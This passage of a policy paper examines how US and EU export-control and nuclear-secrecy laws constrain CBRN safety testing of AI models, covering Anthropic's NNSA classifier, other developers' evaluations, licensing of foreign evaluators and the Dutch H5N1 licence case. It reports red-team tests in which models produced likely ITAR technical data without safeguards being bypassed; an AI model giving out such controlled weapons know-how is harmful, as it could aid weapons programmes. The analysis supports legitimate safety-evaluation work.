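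Zero false alarms on only about 81 benign prompts doesn't rule out a meaningful error rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of benign nuclear conversations would have had roughly a one-in-twelve chance of this result. Even a low error rate matters when misuse is rare. If 20 of 10,000 conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects are harmful, and the classifier catches 19 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 100 false alarms, and roughly five flags in six will be mistakes.

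When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real traffic, it flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic then used a second tool to summarise several flagged conversations together, and the added context showed that they were harmless. The company does not say how many false alarms there were. It reports that the classifier also flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of its own red-teamers, who did not know that the classifier was running. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the classifier would catch subtler attempts, because red-teamers' prompts probably look a lot like the test prompts.

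The test was also weak because Anthropic derived the synthetic prompts from NNSA's examples and then repeatedly adjusted its approach after seeing the results. A classifier tuned this way tends to do better on its own test than on questions from someone who has never seen the list. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and acknowledges that real conversations proved "more complex and surprising" than its synthetic ones. An allied government with its own weapons experts could provide a much better check by writing its own prompts without seeing the American list.

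### Whether a model without secrets needs testing

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the exercise is close to pointless. The institute summarises her view as being that Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help someone build a nuclear weapon is both a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there is nothing for the classifier to block. By the same reasoning, if NNSA's experts failed to extract a secret from Claude during red-teaming, that might show only that Anthropic had no secrets to train it on.

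Anthropic argues in its announcement that the physics behind power reactors also applies to weapons, and that developers must watch whether increasingly capable models can give users dangerous technical knowledge. This case for the classifier does not depend on Claude having seen secrets. It answers part of Khlaaf's objection by explaining why a company might build a filter before it has proof of danger, but it provides no evidence that Claude could give a weapon-maker useful information.

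Khlaaf is very probably right about the training data, since a private company has no lawful way to fill a commercial model with Restricted Data. The inference from this to "nothing to guard" is weaker. John Aristotle Phillips had no secret data either, but the government classified what he wrote. A model can also combine public facts that nobody has yet connected, and models have become better at this. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports improved capabilities for novel mathematical and scientific reasoning. Testing whether such a model has worked out something secret requires someone who knows the secret.

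Users may also supply sensitive material themselves. An engineer in a foreign weapons programme could paste in measurements from a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Claude would not need to know any secrets to help, so a classifier that recognised such a conversation would be useful.

Khlaaf's objection applies more strongly to the conclusions that outsiders might draw from a test. If NNSA had announced in 2024 that Claude 3 Sonnet revealed nothing classified, readers would have been reassured about a model with limited ability to reason beyond its sources, but would have learned almost nothing about the models of 2026. Anthropic disclosed no findings from the pilot. It told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests, but it states in its system cards that it does not publish the results of NNSA's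 evaluations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the public evidence whether NNSA found anything that Khlaaf would accept as a danger.

### What other developers report

OpenAI, Google and Amazon have described testing their AI models on nuclear topics without using government secrets, as far as they have disclosed. Their reports are more detailed than Anthropic's but include less about the steps that governments most want to protect.

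OpenAI was the most explicit about this limit. Its system card for o1, its 2024 model, describes 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, with topics ranging from reactor physics and the theft of radioactive material to weapons design. Another 87 questions required expert knowledge and additional calculations. OpenAI says it used no US classified information or Restricted Data, which restricted its ability to assess certain steps in making a weapon. It adds that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Energy Department's help. OpenAI concluded that o1, with its safeguards, could not meaningfully assist in developing a nuclear weapon, but repeated that the limits of its tests also limited this conclusion. Although OpenAI could vouch for its sources, it could not be sure of the test's legal status, because its question-writers or the model might have produced Restricted Data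 by accident.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how experts divided detailed attack scenarios into stages and briefly summarized what someone could learn about each stage from the internet alone. They then tried to get more than that from the model. In the biological, chemical and radiological scenarios, the main benefit was time saved. The nuclear answers were "generally accurate and actionable" but contained little that was new compared with the web. Outside testers hired by Google to assess nuclear and radiological risks rated the model's potential for misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four levels, and judged its answers too incomplete to give significant help.

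This supports Khlaaf's view for one model in late 2025. But the answers could still have contained secrets, even if they offered "little new compared with the web". Under the government's argument in the Progressive case, a helpful arrangement of public facts could itself be Restricted Data, so the words "accurate and actionable" might concern a government lawyer. Google does not name the outside testers, give their qualifications, or say whether any had a clearance. Testers without clearances could compare the answers with the public literature but not with what weapons laboratories know. If any testers were cleared, their verdict on accuracy would have needed careful review before Google published it.

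Amazon's study shows how much a test's scope can matter. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people without expert knowledge to write attack plans, some with a model's help and some with only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The difference between the groups is the "uplift", or how much the model helped beyond what public tools offer. The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

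In the chemical and biological scenarios, participants planned how to produce the agent and turn it into a weapon. In the nuclear one, they planned how to acquire what they needed, transport it, take it across a border and protect themselves. The nuclear scenario did not cover producing nuclear material or building the device, which is where most of the Restricted Data lies, so the result does not show whether the model would give material help towards building a nuclear bomb. Gupta and colleagues say that real cases inspired the scenario, and smuggling is a reasonable thing to study. But a treaty official who set Amazon's nuclear result beside Google's would be comparing two different tests.

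The developers' newest documents give nuclear weapons little prominence. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic judges the model against thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the contents list has no heading for nuclear evaluations. The contents list in the April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has no such heading either, although the card states that outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for CBRN and other risks. The seven-point safety overview that opens OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses cyberattacks, jailbreaks and the model's alignment, but does not mention nuclear weapons. The companies and NNSA may have continued testing, since a summary can leave out work that raised no alarm, but the lack of detail makes such testing harder for an outsider to follow from one model to the next.

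### What a foreign government could check

A British or Japanese official who had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 exceeds a treaty's nuclear threshold would find one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risks in the model's February 2026 system card. According to that paragraph, Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and relies on its partnership with NNSA. It uses the results to help design safety measures but does not publish them.

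The official can confirm that the programme exists. Wendin Smith, then a senior NNSA official, told Axios in 2024 that the agency's expertise made it well placed to do such evaluations. The official can also confirm that the programme outlasted a change of president, which Axios had thought uncertain, but can check little else. The card states that the partnership exists to evaluate Anthropic's models, but not explicitly that NNSA tested Opus 4.6. It also doesn't specify which version NNSA tested, if any, or whether NNSA had a copy with the safeguards removed, which would show what information the model can provide when safeguards don't block it.

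Anthropic also described the partnership in nearly the same sentences in the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, including the one about high-level metrics and guidance. If the paragraph reads the same for a weaker model and a stronger one, the official cannot tell from it whether nuclear capability rose between them. The statement that results "inform" safety measures would be true whether NNSA found nothing or something alarming.

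Asking Anthropic for more would probably not help. According to the 2025 card, the company withholds some sensitive CBRN results from the public but gives its complete assessment to its outside red-teaming and pre-deployment testing partners. The card also names UK AISI as a source of chemical risk analysis, so a foreign government body can play a real part in that field. On nuclear risks, Anthropic has only NNSA's high-level metrics and guidance to pass on, so it could not give Britain the questions even with every export licence it needed. The British government would have to ask the US government for them, under whatever agreement the two have for nuclear information.

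A state with nuclear weapons laboratories could instead test the public version of Claude with its own secret questions. The test would mostly measure refusals unless Anthropic supplied a version without safeguards. The state would also have no American score for comparison, and might have its own reasons to keep the result secret. A state without such laboratories could at best repeat the kind of test that OpenAI ran on o1, with the same gaps.

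NNSA could make its statements much more useful without releasing any questions. It could name the exact version tested, the date and whether safeguards were on, and state under its own authority whether the model was above or below an agreed level. Even that yes-or-no answer would need a security review, and the parties would have to define the level without seeing the test. A close ally might accept such a statement, but a rival would have reason to doubt it, because the US government would be certifying an American company's product with a test that only Americans had seen. Overcoming that doubt would take something like a sealed test that both sides had helped to set up.

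## US export controls and foreign experts in biological and chemical testing

NNSA could keep its nuclear questions among Americans with security clearances. Biological and chemical testing is harder to restrict in this way, because private companies run much of it and many of the specialists they want to consult are foreign. The pool of outside evaluators is small, and Bloomfield and colleagues name Deloitte Consulting, Nemesys Insights and UK AISI. They also mention a recent paper in *Science*, by researchers in the United States, Switzerland and Britain, that exposed and helped to fix ways of using AI to get past the screening of DNA orders. Under the deemed-export rule, an American company may need a licence to show a test to foreign specialists, even in its own office.

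### Which parts of an evaluation need a licence

A company can release controlled information at several stages of an evaluation. In examples from Bloomfield and colleagues, a Canadian researcher designs prompts to draw out a recipe for ricin, an American contractor shows a British employee testing protocols that reveal how to weaponise anthrax, and a European academic at a US university analyses the final report. Repairing the model's safeguards afterwards may also release such information, since the engineers need to know what the safeguards failed to block.

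Which rules apply depends on the test's content. The EAR's chemical and biological controls, set out in BIS's *Control Policy*, cover know-how for producing or disposing of listed pathogens, toxins and chemical precursors (the ingredients of chemical weapons). They also cover know-how for certain production equipment and for plants that make precursors, including staff training and "consultation on specific problems". A test item in which a model must find the fault in a precursor plant very closely resembles such consultation.

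Suppose "process X", from the earlier imaginary item, is a step in growing a listed virus. The answer key is then production know-how. The answer to a question about how the virus spreads through a hospital probably isn't, because it would not help anyone make the virus.

The ITAR apply when the subject is a weapon. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016) revised Category XIV of the US Munitions List, which covers chemical agents, biological agents and associated equipment. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that even an informal conversation with a foreigner about how a model could help weaponise anthrax might need government authorisation. A test that covers every stage of making a weapon can therefore begin under the EAR and end under the ITAR. This is unfortunate for a treaty, because the stricter rules cover the later stages, which show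 most clearly whether a model is dangerous.

A model trained only on public sources can still produce answers that are subject to export controls. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that an answer written for one user is not a publication, even if anyone can use the model, so someone would have to check whether the information in it had already appeared in public. The ITAR also list particular channels of publication, such as bookshops and libraries, so a fact on an open website can be free of control under the EAR but still controlled under the ITAR.

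Confidential test results generally do not count as public under either regime, and moving the work to a university would not necessarily help. According to BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the exclusion for research that a team intends to publish does not cover controlled technology the team is given to do the research. A foreign postdoctoral researcher might be allowed to read everything her group discovers about a model but still need a licence to see the answer key the group used.

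### Licence-free sharing with Australia Group countries

The EAR place much lighter controls on exports to members of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants, including most Western allies, coordinate their controls to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Under the *Control Policy*, most of the listed production know-how can go to a member without a licence. Some of this leniency dates from December 2023, when BIS's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) removed chemical and biological weapons controls on exports of specified pathogens and toxins to members. A British or Canadian evaluator can now read a large part of a typical biology test without a US licence application.

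The main exception is know-how for producing two toxins, which needs a licence for every country, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The policy identifies the toxins only by their list numbers, but they are probably ricin and saxitoxin, the only toxins in the strictest schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention. If so, the Canadian with the ricin prompts may need a licence even though Canada belongs to the group. A few toxin questions could also delay a 200-item test that could otherwise be sent to London without a licence. Keeping those questions in a separate file should avoid the delay for the rest of the test.

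For other countries, BIS decides each application separately. It refuses if the transfer would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons. Officials also consider the risk of diversion, the recipient's ability to keep the material secure, the strength of the recipient country's export controls and any promises about how the material will be used. A foreign safety institute could give good answers on most of these points. It would have more trouble with the test content, because an answer key has to include some dangerous knowledge to test for it well.

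BIS applies an additional review policy to licence applications for China. It reviews applications for Russia and Belarus under a policy of denial, with narrow exceptions. Parties to a treaty that included Russia could not rely on ordinary licences to send controlled biological answer keys there unless the US government first changed its policy.

States might try to avoid this by writing the test together. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, foreign technology mixed with controlled American technology falls outside the EAR if the American share is no more than 10% of the total value for any destination, or 25% for most destinations. If a British institute assembled a test of 200 equally valuable items, it could include 20 controlled American items under the lower limit, or 50 under the higher. It would have to file a report before relying on this rule.

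BIS designed this calculation for commercial technology, and test questions have no market price. The American questions might also be worth more than average if weapons specialists wrote them. A bigger difficulty is that questions in a test remain separate, unlike ingredients in a manufacturing process. BIS might therefore treat each American question as a US item, which the EAR cover wherever it is. The rule could help with a jointly written question whose answer draws on know-how from several countries, but it is a doubtful basis for sending a set of American questions to a third country.

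### One file and three readers

An American developer in San Francisco wants three employees to read an evaluation file containing the question about process X, the answer key and a graded transcript. The virus is on the EAR list, and none of the material is public. Two of the employees are on work visas, one a Canadian citizen and the other a Brazilian citizen. The third was born in Brazil but is now a US permanent resident. In a second version of the file, the virus has been modified for military use, so the contents fall under the ITAR.

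| Reader | EAR version | ITAR version |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian on a work visa | An export to Canada, but no licence needed | Needs State Department authorisation |
| Brazilian on a work visa | An export to Brazil; needs a BIS licence | Needs State Department authorisation |
| US permanent resident | Not an export | Not an export |

The EAR treats the Canadian and the Brazilian differently only because Brazil does not belong to the Australia Group. BIS might well grant the licence. However, the summary of its November 2026 rule on AI chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, lists Brazil among five countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". That judgement concerns chips, but an official reviewing a biology application also has to consider diversion.

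A change in the Brazilian's immigration status can affect her access more than anything she has done. If she became a permanent resident of Canada last year, BIS would treat sharing the EAR version of the file with her as an export to Canada, and she could read it without a licence. If she receives a US green card, she can read both versions the same day.

The ITAR are stricter because, as Boston College notes, they count every citizenship a reader has held as well as her current residency. A Brazilian with Canadian residency would therefore need an authorisation covering both Canada and Brazil. A Canadian citizen born in Iran could read the EAR version as a Canadian, but for the ITAR version the developer would have to ask the State Department to approve an export to Iran as well.

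The developer's easiest course is to give the file only to US citizens and permanent residents. But this would exclude some good biologists, and other governments would find the result less persuasive because no foreign specialist had examined the test.

### Nuclear know-how under Energy Department rules

Bloomfield and colleagues note that developers usually test for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks at the same time as biological ones. If the file also contained a question on enriching uranium, a BIS licence would not cover that question. Such know-how falls under the Energy Department's rules in 10 CFR Part 810, "Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities". A general authorisation in these rules allows much civil reactor technology to go to a list of approved countries, but know-how for enriching uranium or separating plutonium from used fuel needs specific approval from the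 Secretary of Energy whatever the destination. The nuclear questions most closely related to weapons therefore have no equivalent of the Australia Group's licence-free treatment.

The EAR do cover some nuclear know-how, for civilian items that could also help make a nuclear explosive. Under the *Control Policy*, the most widely controlled of these need a licence for all countries except approved members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules. Brazil is a member, so the Brazilian employee might be free to read a question about a dual-use machine but need a licence for the question about the virus.

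None of these arrangements covers Restricted Data, because an export licence does not authorise anyone to communicate it. A developer would have to sort its nuclear questions before it knew which department to ask, and it might need someone with a clearance to do the sorting.

### What Americans may assist

The EAR restrict people's activities as well as their exports. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* prohibits US persons from supporting the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a BIS licence. Support includes any service or employment that they know "may assist or benefit" such work. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS will deny an application if the support would make a material contribution to such work.

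This prohibition can apply even if nobody transfers a controlled item. The same regulation expressly excludes published information and fundamental research from its restrictions on advanced chip work, but not from those on weapons work. An American could therefore break the law by using an ordinary textbook to help a foreign government's weapons programme, even though anybody may send the textbook abroad.

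Researchers who get a model to describe a biological weapon might worry that they are assisting in its design. Bloomfield and colleagues think that good-faith testing should not count as assistance, but they want BIS to confirm this, because a mistake could lead to prison. They are very likely right about the law, since the prohibition concerns weapons work "in or by" some country, and a confidential test in San Francisco does not normally help anyone's weapons programme.

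A treaty could make the risk more realistic. Suppose an American biologist trains inspectors from a member state to recognise when a model's answer would work. If she knows the state may have a secret weapons programme and the inspectors may pass on what they learn, her lessons could amount to support. A government could reasonably want her to teach them anyway, but she would need written permission.

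Under this rule, anyone physically in the United States also counts as a US person. The Canadian in the example is therefore a US person when she works on the file, even though she is a foreign person when she reads it. BIS's prohibition does not apply where the activity already needs a licence from another department, such as the State Department under the ITAR or the Energy Department under Part 810, so the company does not have to ask two agencies about the same assistance.

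### Licences that take longer than the test

According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a first authorisation can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish their evaluations in weeks. They give no official processing times, so this comparison is rough. If a developer allows three weeks for testing and a licence takes five, the foreign experts will miss the whole test unless the company applies more than two weeks before it begins.

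Applying for a licence before the test is run is difficult because the company can describe the questions but has to guess what the transcripts will contain. A licence to share production know-how on one virus will not cover a transcript if a different virus comes up in the model's answers. A broader request is safer for the company but gives the reviewing official more reason to hesitate.

Different readers may also need different permissions. If a Briton, a Canadian and a Brazilian test a model on both growing an agent and weaponising it, the company would need a BIS licence for the Brazilian and State Department authorisation for all three. It could apply to both agencies at once, but it could not start the full test until both had replied.

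Bloomfield and colleagues write that the result forces a developer to delay the release, use only American experts or risk a violation. This seems somewhat too stark for a large company because, as they also explain, both agencies can grant authorisations that last several years and allow repeated transfers to specified foreign parties. A developer that obtained them in January could use the same British and Canadian specialists for every model it released that year. Delay would still be a problem if a model showed an unexpected ability and the company urgently needed a new expert. It would also be worse for small evaluation firms, which are less likely to have an export lawyer or a stable team.

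For a developer's own staff, Just Security recommends a Technology Control Plan, which universities, national laboratories and defence companies already use. Under the plan, the company logs how employees use its internal models, screens staff, limits access, trains people in export law and carries out regular audits. These controls are especially important for internal models, which may be more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. The plan reduces accidental releases, but the company may still need a licence if a foreign employee needs to read the controlled material.

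Testing under a treaty would probably involve less time pressure than testing before a company's product launch, because states could agree on a test months ahead and name the people who would see it. The harder problem for states is that the United States might refuse to license the recipient.

### Whether models already produce controlled information

These difficulties would be mostly theoretical if models could only give general reference information, so the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel both work, tested models from four leading US developers. It worked with an ITAR expert who had previously assessed for the State Department whether particular items were covered by the regulations, and asked the models about several categories of defence articles on the US Munitions List. According to the institute's account in Just Security, every model produced information in at least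 one category that would probably count as ITAR technical data.

The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards. Someone more determined would probably have obtained more. The finding is fairly worrying because it suggests that an ordinary foreign user could unintentionally receive controlled military information.

The institute presents the tests as a proof of concept. Nobody built anything from the answers to check their accuracy, and a wrong design may not count as technical data. The finding also rests on expert judgement, not a State Department ruling. The institute does not disclose which categories it tested, to avoid helping readers evade the rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether any involved biological or chemical weapons. The tests support the claim that AI models can produce controlled information, but they do not show how often this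 happens or that it happens in a typical biology evaluation.

The institute has good reason to withhold material that other researchers would need to repeat the tests or check whether the expert judged the answers correctly. Treaty parties would face the same problem on a larger scale.

Just Security argues that when a closed model gives a foreign user a controlled answer, the party legally responsible for the export is most plausibly the company that developed the model and gave the user access, because that company decides whom to admit and what safeguards to use. A developer may therefore export controlled information when its model answers a foreign evaluator's question, even if no employee has shown her a file. Giving a foreign institute remote access to a model could require authorisation for whatever the model may write, as well as for the questions.

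### Tests written without controlled information

Some developers avoid the problem by leaving controlled material out of their tests. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a benchmark of several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which the Center for AI Safety and its collaborators released in 2024. Its questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous steps, such as the background a person would need before attempting them. Subject experts checked the questions, and the developers removed sensitive and export-controlled material before publication, with both the EAR and the ITAR in mind. Anyone in any country can now download the benchmark.

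Using WMDP is the simplest legal route for a treaty, because no party needs permission to read the test. However, WMDP measures dangerous knowledge indirectly. A high score shows that a model can answer questions about the surrounding science, and people who know that science are more likely to know the dangerous parts. But a developer could train a model on ordinary virology without making it any better at weaponising a virus, or remove specific hazardous knowledge while leaving the background in place. In either case, the score would mislead a treaty inspector.

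Export law may also restrict screening, since showing a foreign reviewer a question that the developers have not yet removed or published may be a deemed export. The first reviewers may therefore have to be US persons, even for a test that will eventually be public. The developers would also be left with the rejected questions, which would be among the most useful for measuring real danger and the hardest to share.

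### Requests for an exemption

In October 2025 Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to ask for general authorisations for exports and deemed exports related to AI safety work on CBRN and other sensitive subjects. He wanted BIS and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) either to issue these authorisations or to confirm that companies did not need them. OpenAI could then test its models with "vetted personnel" without a long licensing process for each transfer.

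Bloomfield and colleagues cite the letter as evidence that export controls cause operational trouble. It is some evidence, since a company would have little reason to invent this complaint. But the letter gives no example of a test that OpenAI delayed or abandoned. The request also takes up a few lines in an eleven-page document that is mainly about electricity and asks for many other kinds of regulatory relief.

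On the same page of the letter, OpenAI also asked for immunity for companies that test whether their models produce child abuse material, but only if they worked under strict containment and the Justice Department or a similarly reputable body had cleared their protocols. For CBRN testing, it proposed only that the personnel be vetted. It did not say who would vet them or what would happen to the transcripts afterwards. An official might reasonably ask for conditions comparable to those for child abuse material before letting weapons know-how leave the country.

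Bloomfield and colleagues propose an EAR licence exception and a matching ITAR exemption that would let approved organisations test models with foreign specialists without applying for a licence each time. The specialists would have to come from specified low-risk countries, and the organisations would have to screen staff, follow biosecurity protocols, keep records for government review and accept periodic audits. In the meantime, BIS and DDTC could publish guidance on which licences to use, offer faster decisions with guaranteed response times, and confirm that genuine testing does not violate the limits on US persons.

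For biology and chemistry, most of the benefit would come from the ITAR exemption. Nationals of Australia Group countries can already see most EAR-controlled biological know-how without a licence, so an EAR exception would add little for them beyond the two toxins. An ITAR exemption would let the Canadian in San Francisco read the second version of the file. The Brazilian's access would depend on whether officials considered Brazil low-risk. A treaty partner such as China would almost certainly gain nothing.

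Neither proposal would solve the nuclear problem. OpenAI's specific request names BIS and DDTC, and Bloomfield and colleagues ask the same two agencies to extend their reforms to nuclear testing. Neither agency can release Restricted Data or authorise what the Energy Department controls under Part 810. A company with both new exemptions could still be unable to show a foreign expert its questions on uranium enrichment.

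Some of the legal pressure on companies may also be worth keeping. A developer may be liable for an export if its public model gives controlled biological information to foreign users. Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules relaxed for testing, but they think this liability gives companies a useful reason to find out what their models can do. Just Security adds that civil export penalties follow a strict liability standard, so a company does not automatically escape them because a user tricked the model. Ignorance is a poor defence to strict liability, so this incentive differs from the one that Zhang and Henderson identified in nuclear law, where a company might avoid testing in order to claim ignorance.

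Export-control liability gives companies little incentive to test their models if they see no prospect of a penalty. Just Security reported that neither BIS nor DDTC had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs, and it doubted that any developer could prevent every controlled answer. A narrow exemption would preserve more of the incentive than a general authorisation without conditions if it required companies to keep test records and left them liable for what their public models export.

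As of early December 2026, neither Commerce nor the State Department appears to have published a general authorisation, an exemption or specific guidance for CBRN testing. The summary of Commerce's November rule covers chips, data centres and the formal repeal of an earlier rule on AI exports, but does not mention safety testing. In June, Commerce briefly applied export controls to two Anthropic models (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). Mayer Brown (2026) warned that a broad reading of the June order could apply to foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems.

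Companies may also find it harder to get advice. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes Commerce as emphasising enforcement more and engaging less with industry. BIS increasingly uses "is informed" letters, which HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes as an informal way to impose licence requirements on particular exporters. Some developers may have obtained licences for their foreign testers without this becoming public, because the agencies do not normally publish individual decisions. Such a licence would cover only the people and the know-how named in it, so a foreign government could not use it to obtain the same test.

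## The Dutch bird flu licence case and secrecy laws outside the United States

A European institute that wrote its own biological test questions would escape most US export law but would have to comply with the European Union's. The EU also requires licences for know-how that could help someone make a biological weapon, and in 2012 the Dutch government applied that requirement to a scientific paper about bird flu. According to *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017), no European government had previously required a scientist to get an export licence before submitting a manuscript to an international journal.

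Like a good answer key, the paper was unclassified and written with peaceful aims, but it might still have helped someone make a weapon.

### Fouchier's paper and its two licences

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that people very rarely catch from one another. About half of the people with confirmed infections have died, although the true death rate is probably much lower. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread through the air. With funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), his team genetically altered the virus and then infected one ferret after another until it passed between them without contact. Ferrets' respiratory systems resemble those of humans, so the new virus could presumably spread between people too.

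Fouchier announced the result in September 2011 and sent a paper to the American journal Science. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked at universities in Wisconsin and Tokyo, submitted a similar study to Nature. Science referred Fouchier's paper to the NIH, which consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US board advising on research that could be misused. In December the board recommended that both papers leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Charatsis points out in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* that the US government relied on this advice and did not use export controls.

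The Dutch government had no such board. Many officials wanted to block publication, but no law let them do so directly, according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, describes the export licence as the only instrument officials thought they had.

The Dutch government first used its export-licensing power in this case for a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting. In February 2012 the WHO gathered influenza and public health experts in Geneva, outside the EU, to discuss the two studies. The state secretary for economic affairs, Henk Bleker, licensed the transfer of the detailed findings under strict conditions, and only for discussion among a small group of health experts. Ministers reported the licence and its conditions in a letter of 7 March, printed in *Vogelpestcrisis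 (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), a file of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

This February licence is a better precedent for AI tests than the more famous one that followed. It let researchers share details at an international meeting, without making them public, that a US board wanted to keep out of print. Another institute could not simply copy the licence, because the letter does not list the conditions. Ministers also noted that no experts on security or non-proliferation had attended the meeting, so the group was well placed to judge the health benefits of the research but less so to judge the risk of misuse.

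The Geneva group preferred full publication and thought a shortened paper would add nothing. In March the US board reversed its advice and voted 12 to 6 for publishing a revised version of Fouchier's paper, which Science was ready to print.

On 19 April, the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that the manuscript contained detailed information about developing or making a listed pathogen, so Fouchier needed a licence before he could offer it to Science. The same applied to a third paper he had written with Kawaoka and a Cambridge researcher. Enemark reports that anyone who exported such information without a licence faced up to six years in prison or a €78,000 fine. Scientists called the demand censorship. Bleker replied in the Tweede Kamer that publication was not banned and that the document only needed an export licence.

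On 23 April the government brought thirty experts to The Hague, including the editors of both journals and officials from the United States, Japan, Britain, Vietnam and Indonesia. Two of those countries had supplied virus material for the research. The government later told the Tweede Kamer that the meeting was meant to help it weigh the risks and benefits, not to reach conclusions. Fouchier applied for the licence under protest the next day. On 27 April Bleker (2012), in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, announced that he had granted it after taking into account the US board's advice and the US government's decision to follow that advice. Science published the paper in June, and it is now free to read.

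The Dutch decision therefore depended partly on an American one, although the two countries used different legal tools. The licence also came after American editors, officials and advisers had read an earlier version of the paper in 2011, apparently without one. A treaty body could easily have the same problem if a scientist emailed a draft question abroad for comment before anyone had checked whether it was controlled.

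### What the courts decided

The Erasmus Medical Center objected to the licence requirement even though it had obtained the licence. The government rejected the objection in December 2012, and the dispute went to the district court in Haarlem. Both sides accepted that H5N1 was on the EU's control list and that the rules covered technology for it. They disagreed over two exclusions:

- Information is "in the public domain" if someone has made it available without restrictions on its further dissemination.
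- "Basic scientific research" is work done principally to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

Fouchier argued that scientists had published methods for modifying flu viruses since 2000, and that his team had merely applied them systematically. He also said the purpose of the work was to understand how flu viruses become able to spread through the air. The government answered that known methods could lead to new results. It accepted that the project's overall aim might be fundamental, but said the individual experiments had practical aims.

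In September 2013 the court agreed with the government on both points. It read the exclusions narrowly because the main purpose of the EU regulation was to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It found that Fouchier's team had made choices that led to entirely new outcomes, so the paper went beyond what was already public. It also found that making a bird flu virus spread between mammals was a practical goal. The court added that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work counted as basic research.

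The ruling on public information seems reasonable. As in the Progressive case, the court found something new in the document, so it did not have to rule on a document that only arranged published facts.

The ruling on basic research is harder to defend. If a court looks at one stage at a time, nearly every experiment has a practical aim, such as making the apparatus work or the virus grow. Charatsis notes that the definition seems to come from a manual on research statistics by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and that the same manual recognises basic research "oriented" towards future uses. Fouchier's own statements did not help his case. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told The Trench that Fouchier called the work fundamental in court but elsewhere said it was aimed at preventing or treating bird flu.

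After the ruling, CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would also need an export licence. But the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the judgment in mid-2015 (published accounts give dates from 18 June to 18 July) without deciding whether the work was basic research or whether the government had been right to demand a licence.

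The appeal court decided the case on whether Fouchier still had anything to gain. He had asked for a licence and received one without restrictions, and the paper had appeared. Charatsis explains that, in the court's view, he had suffered no damage apart from legal fees, and he could not ask for a ruling only because it might matter in future cases. The government should therefore never have considered the objection, and the district court should not have heard the case.

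The Dutch government regarded the litigation as supporting its approach, although the judgment that had endorsed that approach no longer had legal force. Van der Bruggen told The Trench that researchers generally assumed they still needed a licence. He thought someone could test the rule in court, either before applying for a licence or after being refused one.

An institute that applies for a licence to share tests with allies would usually get one, but it therefore could not get a court to rule on whether it needed the licence. To get a ruling, it has to delay sharing the test while it sues, or share it without a licence and risk prosecution.

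### How current EU law treats know-how

Regulation 2021/821 replaced the 2009 regulation at issue in the Fouchier case and keeps the same two exclusions. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's non-binding guidance for researchers on the new regulation, defines technology as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of goods, which can take the form of technical data or technical assistance.

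An export includes emailing such information outside the EU's customs territory, making it available electronically to people outside it, or describing it to them over the telephone. A tester in Rotterdam would export the answer key on "process X", the imaginary step in growing a listed virus, by reading it over the telephone to a colleague in London or by carrying it there on her laptop. Unlike the American rules, the definition contains no provision on encryption.

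The same tester can email the answer key to Berlin without a licence, because the regulation requires licences within the EU only for a short list of especially sensitive items. She can also generally show it to a Brazilian colleague in her office, because the EU has no general deemed-export rule.

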